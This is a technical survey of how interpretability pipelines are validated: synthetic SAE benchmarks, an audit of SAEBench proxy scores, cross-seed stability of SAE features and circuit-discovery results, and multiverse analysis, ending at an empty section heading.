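Nobody has a list of the features that a language model actually uses, so researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on features they have planted themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 known features, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confines some planted features to a small shared space, where SAEs recover them less consistently. *SharedSAE* (2026) studies real models but also uses planted concepts to check whether training one dictionary for several language models loses anything. With 512 planted concepts in three synthetic models, the shared dictionary recovered exactly as many as separate matching for each model did.

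The most elaborate planted dictionary comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A synthetic activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, cᵢ is its strength (zero for most features) and *b* is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. Since there are far more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

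The benchmark copies several properties that researchers believe real features have. A few features are active often and most are rare, with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.0005. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active at the same time. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog", and "dog" excludes "bird".

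Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations and compare them with the true features using two scores. The MCC is the average cosine similarity when each SAE feature is paired with a different true feature. F1 measures how well each SAE feature's activity matches that of its closest true feature, and is 1 only if the two are active at exactly the same times.

The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had labels, which the SAEs lacked, so the comparison is uneven. But the probes' scores show that a linear method could recover these features from the activations, so noise in the activations can't explain the whole gap.

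The benchmark also included a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks its features one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation still unexplained. It reconstructed the activations more accurately than any other design but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved further while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it improves reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. On a real model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

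### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Researchers who develop SAEs for real models compare them with proxy scores, many of which are in a suite called SAEBench. Each of these evaluations is itself a pipeline, which takes an SAE and returns a number. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them. Chanin is also one of the people who built the suite. Four of the six matter most here:

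- *Sparse probing* trains a probe that may use only *k* of the SAE's features to recognise something, such as a text's language. A high accuracy with a small *k* suggests that a few features capture the concept.
- *sae-probes* does the same on 113 datasets instead of 5, and chooses the probe's penalty by cross-validation.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It switches off the *N* features that most affect one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
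- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data in which, say, every doctor is a man. It then switches off the *N* features most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

The other two are *autointerp*, which tests whether a language model can describe features well enough to predict when they are active, and *RAVEL*, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

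To measure repeatability, Chanin ran every evaluation five times with different random seeds on one published SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, so any differences came from the evaluation. Next, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 checkpoints along the way and scored them all. A good score should not get steadily worse as an SAE trains. Finally, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the planted dictionary, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and checked whether each proxy gave the same ranking as the ground truth.

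In the following table, variation is the standard deviation across the five seeds divided by the mean. The last column shows the rank correlation with MCC across the 35 synthetic SAEs.

| Score | Variation across seeds | As the four SAEs train | Correlation with truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.2% | rises for all | not tested |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 (4 in the last column) | 0.3% | rises for all | +0.76 |
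| TPP, *N* = 10 | 39% | rises for all | −0.03 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 2.8% | falls for all | +0.60 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 4.4% | falls for two | +0.65 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 6.2% | falls for all | −0.64 |

**TPP.** An analyst who chose *N* by repeatability would take 500, where the score varies by only 2.8%. But at that setting all four SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, losing between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens. The rankings were also stable when Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each. With *N* = 500, the same variant scored best for every seed, and the others ranked almost identically. Since the score falls during training, the "best" variant was the one that had lost the least.

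The standard deviation across seeds was 0.010 at both settings. The variation looks much smaller at 500 because the average score is 0.345 there and 0.025 at 10. Switching off more features damages the probes more, which allows a higher score whether or not the SAE is better. Any stability measure that divides by the size of the estimate has this weakness.

The synthetic evidence against TPP with *N* = 500 is weaker than the evidence from the training curves. TPP had a correlation of +0.60 with the truth, although Chanin's control casts doubt on that result. An SAE with 4,096 features cannot learn all 16,384 features in the synthetic data, and Chanin assumes that it learns the most frequent ones. A score based on the other 12,288 should therefore not track the SAE's quality, but TPP's correlation was even higher on those, at +0.71. Against F1, the other measure of truth, TPP's correlation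 on the frequent features was −0.49. The training test assumes that SAEs improve with training, which seems safe here because reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's main score all improved over the same checkpoints.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the synthetic data, whose features were exactly the 4,096 most frequent true ones. With the standard setting of *N* = 10, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With *N* = 500, the ranking was roughly reversed, possibly because switching off 499 other features can only do harm when a single feature captures gender perfectly, while a worse SAE spreads gender over many features, so switching them off helps.

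Chanin also tested SCR on three variants of the synthetic data. The correlation between SCR's ranking of the SAEs and the true ranking ranged from +0.90, when features varied more in strength, to −0.10, when they were active more often. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The low rank of the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against SCR, because a perfect SAE should rank first.

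**Probing.** Chanin calls sae-probes the most reliable score in the audit. It hardly varied between seeds, rose throughout training and separated the four differently designed SAEs better than any other score except those based on reconstruction. Chanin attributes these results to the larger number of datasets and the cross-validated penalty. But the evidence that the score is valid is indirect, because the synthetic test used ordinary sparse probing instead of the 113 datasets of sae-probes.

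Probing has two other weaknesses. First, it can show that an SAE is bad but can hardly distinguish a good one from a better one. With *k* = 16, its accuracy on single frequent features was above 0.99 for almost every synthetic SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Second, it tests the encoder, which decides when features are active, but ignores the decoder, which holds their directions. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that every feature had the wrong direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the TPP, SCR and RAVEL scores all collapsed. Sparse probing correlates with MCC, which measures decoder directions, because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together. It would still miss a faulty decoder in an SAE with a good encoder.

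Most scores also failed to separate similar SAEs. Only 7 of 34 showed a clear difference between the four variants, each trained from three seeds. The seven were four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, and one RAVEL score. For nine scores, the best variant was different for every seed, though this would happen 38% of the time by chance. A researcher who compares four small changes to an SAE with a single run of a score that doesn't clearly separate them will mostly be choosing by luck.

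### Whether synthetic data resemble real activations

Real activations may differ from simulated ones, and simulated data tend to favour pipelines that share the simulator's assumptions. Kay's parametric fit, for example, used the same formula as the true curve. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, and SynthSAEBench generates its data in exactly that way. Real networks may represent some concepts as curved surfaces or other shapes, and an SAE's success on the benchmark is not evidence that it would handle those well.

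Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Failures should therefore count for more than successes. This argument is sound for the assumption of fixed directions, but some of the benchmark's other settings could make it harder than a real model. For example, its directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If real models of that size have far fewer features, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still work well on them.

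They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly real features are correlated, and that there may be "unknown unknowns". Their main evidence that the benchmark is realistic is that it reproduces five findings from real language models. For example, the SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not the best for probing, and SAE features do worse than ordinary probes. This makes it more credible that the ranking of these five designs carries over to real models. It is weaker evidence about a new design, whose performance might depend on a property of real activations that the benchmark lacks.

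Varying the settings shows which conclusions depend on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the features' correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchies. Matching Pursuit still reconstructed the data best, and the Matryoshka design, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, generally recovered the features best. But when features varied more in strength, the standard SAE with an L1 penalty had the best MCC. A developer who had started with such features might have recommended a different design. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) varies the settings in its main experiment, which covers 16 combinations of dictionary size and how unevenly the features are used in the data.

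The audit's conclusions also depend on the settings. On the standard synthetic data, sparse probing mostly passed the control, because its correlation with the truth was only 0.23 when the probes targeted features that the SAEs had no room for. That correlation rose to about 0.7 in two of the three variants. Chanin suggests that when the rarer features are active often enough, a probe can detect them indirectly through correlated features that the SAE did learn.

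Some evaluations cannot use synthetic activations. Autointerp needs text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change. As a compromise, researchers can train a real network on a task with a known structure. Chanin cites tests of SAEs on networks trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know the board position at every move. They can check whether features correspond to facts about the board, though the network may not represent the board in the terms people use.

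### Averages of real measurements as a substitute for the truth

Kay's partial answer to the objection is to use real data with many repeated measurements. The analyst averages them, treats the average as the truth and tests how well each method recovers it from one or a few measurements. In a language model, a researcher could measure the effect of removing each attention head on 100,000 prompts, then check how closely a pipeline reproduces those effects from 400 other prompts. Because the data are real, the test doesn't depend on a simulator being realistic. The average still contains some noise, so a perfect match is neither possible nor desirable.

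Faes, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues tried this in *Evaluating the effect of denoising submillimeter auditory fMRI data with NORDIC* (2024), using brain scans of ten people listening to short sequences of tones. NORDIC is a denoising method that splits a scan into its principal components and discards those it can't distinguish from random noise. Faes and colleagues averaged all but one of each person's six to eight raw runs and correlated the average with the remaining run, before and after denoising.

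Denoising with NORDIC generally made the estimated responses more reliable between random halves of the runs. It also made them smaller in most of the regions studied, which Faes and colleagues compare to the effect of a penalty in regression. They found this shrinkage by comparing the size of the responses before and after denoising. It didn't show up in the correlation with the average of the other runs, the substitute for the truth, which didn't change significantly. They also found traces of the response to the tones in what NORDIC had removed.

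The raw responses might have been too large, because noise in this kind of scan can inflate the signal. Faes and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that it would not explain why the discarded part contained responses to the tones.

The correlation was a poor choice for finding shrinkage, but the same average could have served better with a different measure. In the notation of the attention-head example, suppose a pipeline multiplies the scores from one run by *c*, and the reference is the average of *n* other raw runs. The slope of a line that predicts the run's scores from the reference is

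slope = c × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance/n)

Noise in the reference lowers the slope by the same factor for raw and shrunken scores, so the slope for shrunken scores is exactly *c* times the slope for raw scores. If the signal and noise variances are both 1 and there are six other runs, the slope is 0.86 for the raw scores and 0.43 for scores that the pipeline has halved.

A single slope would still have missed part of the problem with NORDIC, because NORDIC did not shrink all responses equally. The estimated responses changed most where the signal was weak compared with the noise. They also shrank more near the surface of the cortex than deeper down, which reduced the difference between layers that such scans often aim to measure. Averaging more denoised runs might not recover the lost signal, because if the method removes a small effect from every run as noise, the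 effect will be missing from the average too. The reference therefore has to come from raw data.

Averaging the raw data doesn't remove an error that all 100,000 prompts share, so a pipeline that correctly removed the error would look more biased than one that reproduced it.

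## Repeated extraction from trained models

Rerunning a pipeline on a real network avoids the doubts about synthetic data, but the analyst can only see how well the results agree. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuits, a large part of the result usually changes between runs.

### Matching features across seeds

An analyst can't compare two SAE dictionaries entry by entry, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at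 least 0.7 in each.

Their main experiment used Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Most of the other features had only a loosely related counterpart in the other SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared.

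Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

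### The L1 penalty and stability

Paulo and Belrose also compared SAE designs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even when both had the same number of active features.

The L1 penalty also shrinks activations. Suppose a single feature is active and its correct strength is *a*. The SAE chooses a strength *z* that minimises

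(a − z)² + λz

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best choice is z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a strength of 10 becomes 9 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. A TopK SAE would leave the 10 alone.

Paulo and Belrose did not vary shrinkage separately, so their study does not show that shrinkage makes L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. The two designs also differ in how they choose which features are active. The study's stability measure compares directions, which don't change when activations get smaller. Gated SAEs are some evidence against shrinkage as the cause. They use the L1 penalty to choose the active features but estimate their strengths separately, which avoids most of the shrinkage, and they also shared more features than TopK SAEs did.

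Another possible explanation is that the L1 penalty selects among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose every activation lies along one of two perpendicular directions, and a TopK SAE may use two features at a time. It can reconstruct the activations perfectly with features along those two directions, with two features 120 degrees apart that have both directions between them, or with many pairs at angles between 90 and 120 degrees, so the result depends on the seed. The feature strengths add up to 41% more with the 120-degree pair, so the L1 penalty is lower for the correct pair. Here the penalty would make the SAE more stable and its directions more accurate, but would still make the feature strengths too small.

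Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues compare SAE designs in more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They train many SAEs from different seeds and pick one as the anchor. Each anchor feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other SAEs that contain a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The following results are for GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU is an SAE design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

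| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

In the first two rows, an analyst who chose by stability would take the L1 SAE and lose six points of explained variance. Shrinkage probably causes some of that loss, since activations that are too small add to the reconstruction error. Weaker reconstruction doesn't fully explain the L1 design's stability, because in the middle two rows the designs explain about the same amount of variance and the L1 SAE is still clearly more stable. In the last two rows, JumpReLU matches TopK's explained variance with a third as many unstable features.

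### What stable and unstable features contribute

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

To find out which features mattered more, the researchers switched off random sets of stable features and, in separate tests, random sets of unstable ones. They measured the loss of explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. That more than makes up for the difference in frequency, although stable features also had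 more of the very strong activations.

Switching off unstable features did little damage on either measure, while switching off far fewer stable ones did much more. Stability was therefore informative in this network, because the features that recurred across runs accounted for most of its function. This makes sense for a method trained to reduce reconstruction error, since training pushes each run toward the directions that reduce it most. But both measures are averages over all tokens, so a rare feature could matter a great deal for the few inputs on which it is active and hardly affect either average.

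Unstable features also more often tracked spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often tracked constructions, such as "so as to". In descriptions of the features written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%, respectively.

Unstable features still contained real signal. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable features, then measured how well those dimensions captured the unstable features of another SAE. The first SAE's dimensions did this almost as well as the second SAE's own. The SAEs trained from different seeds had learned different features in much the same region of activation space.

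Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation. They planted 80 ordinary features in a 32-dimensional space, along with another 20 that all lay in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in almost every SAE, but the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs recovered the plane better than chance. In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger, with an effective dimension of 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Agreement on such a large region is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. Still, an analyst who wants to know whether a network represents something in a region should compare whole regions across seeds, because matching single features can miss the agreement.

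Instability also depends heavily on the setup, so a stability figure from one layer or dictionary size is a poor guide to another. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. In the later study, making the dictionary four times larger cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M.

### Predicting stability from one run

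Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use a single TopK SAE to predict which of its features would reappear in other SAEs. They trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M to identify the stable features, then fitted a classifier to six statistics of each feature. It ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a classifier that used only how often the feature was active.

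The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that training runs with different seeds would all learn an isolated direction but could learn different directions in a crowded region.

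Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active, to check whether features in crowded regions were matched only because the other SAE had so many directions nearby. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. The matched features therefore responded to the same inputs, though the test doesn't show that they play the same role in the network's computation.

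The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, after rescaling the statistics, on GPT-2. It could save an analyst many training runs, but it predicts stability, so it would not filter out an error that every seed repeats.

All three studies trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, so they tested only whether results were stable when the starting weights changed. Lim and colleagues note that using the same data and order probably makes features easier to match.

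### The argument for requiring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how well their dictionaries agree across training runs. If features change with the random seed, other teams can't replicate a finding about a particular feature, and researchers have to label thousands of features again for every new SAE. Methods that use a feature to steer a model, or that remove the feature, also assume it is well defined.

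Song and colleagues measure agreement between runs with the MCC, the matching score from the planted-dictionary tests, but they compare two trained SAEs instead of an SAE and the ground truth. In a simulation with 16 planted features and 16 dictionary entries, agreement between runs rose as agreement with the ground truth rose, and both reached about 0.97 for TopK SAEs. They therefore propose using agreement between runs as a stand-in for agreement with the ground truth.

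Other simulations by Song and colleagues show that agreement between runs can differ from how well each run matches the truth. With 80 planted features and 160 entries, each SAE matched the truth at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77 because they used the spare entries differently. Another simulation, with 800 planted features and 80 entries, divided the features into groups and let only features from the same group be active together. Increasing the number of groups from one to 100 raised the agreement between runs from 0.62 to 0.67, while the match with the truth stayed at about 0.74.

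They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. Two of them must learn the same features, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, different combinations of *k* features always give different activations, and the data cover enough combinations. To ensure that coverage, the theorem uses k × C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of an SAE's *F* features. With k = 20 and F = 16,384, that is about 10¹³³ examples, while Song and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs may agree with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

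On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82 and standard L1 SAEs 0.47, the reverse of the ranking in the two earlier studies. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the highest agreement, rather than comparing the designs at equal sparsity. Many features in their L1 SAEs were also hardly ever active, and such features rarely match anything. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers train and tune the SAEs.

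Choosing settings by agreement can favour heavily constrained SAEs. On Pythia, the winning TopK SAE had the smallest *k* of the six Song and colleagues tried, and the winning L1 SAE had the largest penalty, so a wider search might have chosen even more constrained SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, however, both winners came from the middle of the range. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that every run finds the same incomplete set of features. In one of their simulations, recovery of the planted features was best when *k* matched the true number of active features and fell sharply when *k* was smaller.

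### Ways to make SAEs more stable

One way to make runs agree is to restrict what the dictionary may contain. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues require every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Using all the activations would be too expensive, so they first summarise them with 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from these averages:

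D = WC + Λ

Here *D* is the dictionary, *C* holds the cluster centres, *W* the weights and Λ the small departures. Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models. The following results are for DINOv2, where stability is the average cosine between matched features across four runs. The last two rows show older methods of factorising data.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
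| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |

Choosing by stability alone would favor convex NMF by a small margin, even though it has by far the worst reconstruction. The archetypal SAE is almost as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs about as well as a normal SAE.

Part of its stability may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts equal to one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary, which can create agreement by itself. Paulo and Belrose suspect that other researchers could match features between layers of Gemma 2 because every SAE in that collection had used the same seed. Computing new cluster centres from different images for each run would be a stricter test.

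Fel and colleagues also ran two tests that don't depend on agreement. The first checked whether the dictionary contained the directions that an image classifier uses to tell its classes apart. For ConvNeXt with 32,000 features, the average cosine similarity between each direction and its closest feature was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the best archetypal version. With a small dictionary, though, some relaxed versions did worse than the TopK SAE.

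The second test used collages of four objects to check whether single features could tell which objects were present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. The four objects came from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%. The TopK SAE was therefore not far above guessing, and the archetypal SAE's gain was larger than it looks.

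These results support the method better than its stability does. The constraint could still cause a repeatable error. If a concept never occurs without certain others, no average of real activations contains it alone, so every run would return the same mixture. The method may also not carry over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

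They propose instead pooling features from several SAEs trained with different seeds, dropping near-duplicates and estimating how often each remaining feature reappears. They use the 16,384 most reproducible features as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a normal one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE that started from the least reproducible features did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. During the brief training, some of the most reproducible features moved toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

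On SAEBench, single-feature probing accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. SCR fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and TPP from 0.107 to 0.090. Chanin's audit found serious problems with SCR and TPP, so these declines are not very worrying. But the gain in probing is small, and probing ignores the decoder, which holds the directions that pooling selects. Pooling removes features that depend on the seed but keeps any mistake that most seeds make.

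### Circuits from resampled prompts

Circuits are less stable than the best SAE dictionaries. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three simple tasks: working out who receives something in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

The first step is to score every connection. The exact method replaces the signal in a connection with the one produced by an altered prompt, and measures how the output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so this is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the result quickly by multiplying the change in the signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that signal.

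Méloux and colleagues compared exact scores with EAP scores in GPT-2 small. With exact scores, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. EAP's scores were usually smaller than the exact ones, and so were their standard deviations. An analyst who compared only the standard deviations would therefore prefer EAP, even though its scores varied more relative to their means.

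A connection's average score can be reliable even when its score varies widely across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But when many connections score close to the cutoff, even small errors can change which ones get into the circuit.

To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset. Each was the same size as the original, but some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole pipeline on each dataset and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. They also tried new datasets of the same kind, as well as paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network.

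| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The paraphrasing row leaves out the verb task because that task's prompts were too simple to reword. When every row covers the same models and tasks, the Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap is even larger.

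New datasets gave much more stable circuits than bootstrap datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording better than it survives sampling noise. Sampling noise can't easily explain the difference, though, because a bootstrap sample and a fresh sample of the same size should give averages that vary about equally. The circuit error also changed a great deal, from 0.66 with bootstrap datasets to 0.15 with new ones for Llama on the story task, so the datasets probably differ in some other way, such as size or difficulty. The bootstrap result is still a good reason not to trust a circuit from one dataset.

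Two circuits can also be almost equally faithful but share few connections. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of the pipeline found a circuit of 10 connections for the year task, with an error of 0.20, and another found a circuit of 28 connections, with an error of 0.19. The two circuits had only three connections in common, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086.

The equal errors may be less impressive than they seem. On the story task, circuits with 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 connections all had an error of 0.69, so the connections may be contributing almost nothing. The same could be true on the year task, where five of the seven circuits had an error of exactly 0.20. To tell, an analyst would need to know the error of an empty or random circuit.

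### A stability threshold and shrunken circuit scores

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is at least about 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap datasets. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have to share 18 to reach that threshold. They stress that the number is tentative and also recommend reporting how much the circuit error varies.

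Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in the bootstrap results would pass, the verb task in GPT-2 small. All 100 datasets gave the same circuit for that task, with an error of 0.08. GPT-2's circuit for the story task would fail with an index of 0.67, although it gave the same answer as the full network on 89% of prompts. Llama's circuits for the verb task had an index of 0.80 across new datasets, right at the threshold, but disagreed with the full network on 77% of prompts.

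The threshold is useful as a warning against presenting one circuit as the only explanation. It can't test whether a circuit is right, because a fixed circuit or a very large one would also pass. A safer rule would correct the index for chance and set a separate limit on circuit error, measured on new prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest making circuits more stable by replacing the average score with a shrinkage estimator or a robust statistic, or by favouring connections whose effects vary little. Greater stability would not be evidence that such a change had worked, as the algebra of shrinkage shows.

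These methods could remove connections that matter only for some prompts. Suppose one connection has an effect of 10 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, while another has an effect of 1 on every prompt. Both have a mean of 1, but the first has a standard deviation of 3. A rule that favours low variance would keep the second and might drop the first, although the network may depend on the first for certain kinds of prompt. The median, a common robust statistic, would be 0 for the first connection in almost every sample, so it would be very stable but hide the effect completely.

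An analyst who shrinks the scores should therefore base the amount of shrinkage on the uncertainty of the average, not on the spread across prompts. With 100 prompts, the average for the first connection has an error variance of 9/100 = 0.09. If true effects vary across connections with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the adaptive formula from brain imaging gives the group mean a weight of 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, which shrinks the score from 1 to 0.92. Mistakenly using the variance across prompts would give a weight of 9/10 = 0.9 and shrink the score to 0.1.

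In a model as small as GPT-2, an analyst can check the result with the slope test used for denoised brain scans, taking exact scores from a large separate set of prompts as the reference. The analyst should also compute the slope separately for connections that matter on only a few prompts, because their scores are the most vulnerable to distortion.

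## Results under different reasonable analysis choices

Rerunning a pipeline on new data or with a new seed does not change the analyst's settings. A pipeline can therefore give the same answer every time while an equally reasonable and repeatable pipeline gives a different one.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that the strength of the L2 penalty, which many probes also use, can change which features matter most to a classifier. Bensmail trained logistic classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 random splits of the patients, and recorded the 50 genes that mattered most to each classifier. Strongly and weakly penalised classifiers differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong penalties and in none with weak ones, while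 CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits with strong penalties and 87 with weak ones. An analyst using either strong or weak penalties would have got fairly repeatable results, and accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Running every defensible combination

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and check how much the conclusion changes. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in psychology in *Increasing Transparency*, where they reanalysed a study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that religiosity varied with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Those researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next cycle, who counted as single and whom to exclude.

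Steegen et al. took alternatives from the same group's other papers where they could. They had five definitions of fertile days, two estimates of the next cycle, three definitions of single, three options for one exclusion rule and two for another. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of which were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result, and the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. This shows that the published result depended on choices that could easily have been made differently. All 120 results come from the same women, so they aren't independent tests, and 7 out of 120 is not a p-value.

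Steegen et al. wanted to expose this kind of fragility and find the choices responsible. *IPMAN* (2026) points out that users of specification curve analysis, a related method, also want to test the hypothesis jointly across all the combinations of choices, and that the two aims are hard to reconcile.

Averaging over the combinations also leaves the results dependent on the analyst. Bensmail simulated analysts who each averaged gene importance over a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. Which single classifier best matched a report depended mostly on where the analyst had centred the range (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range.

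### A multiverse of circuits

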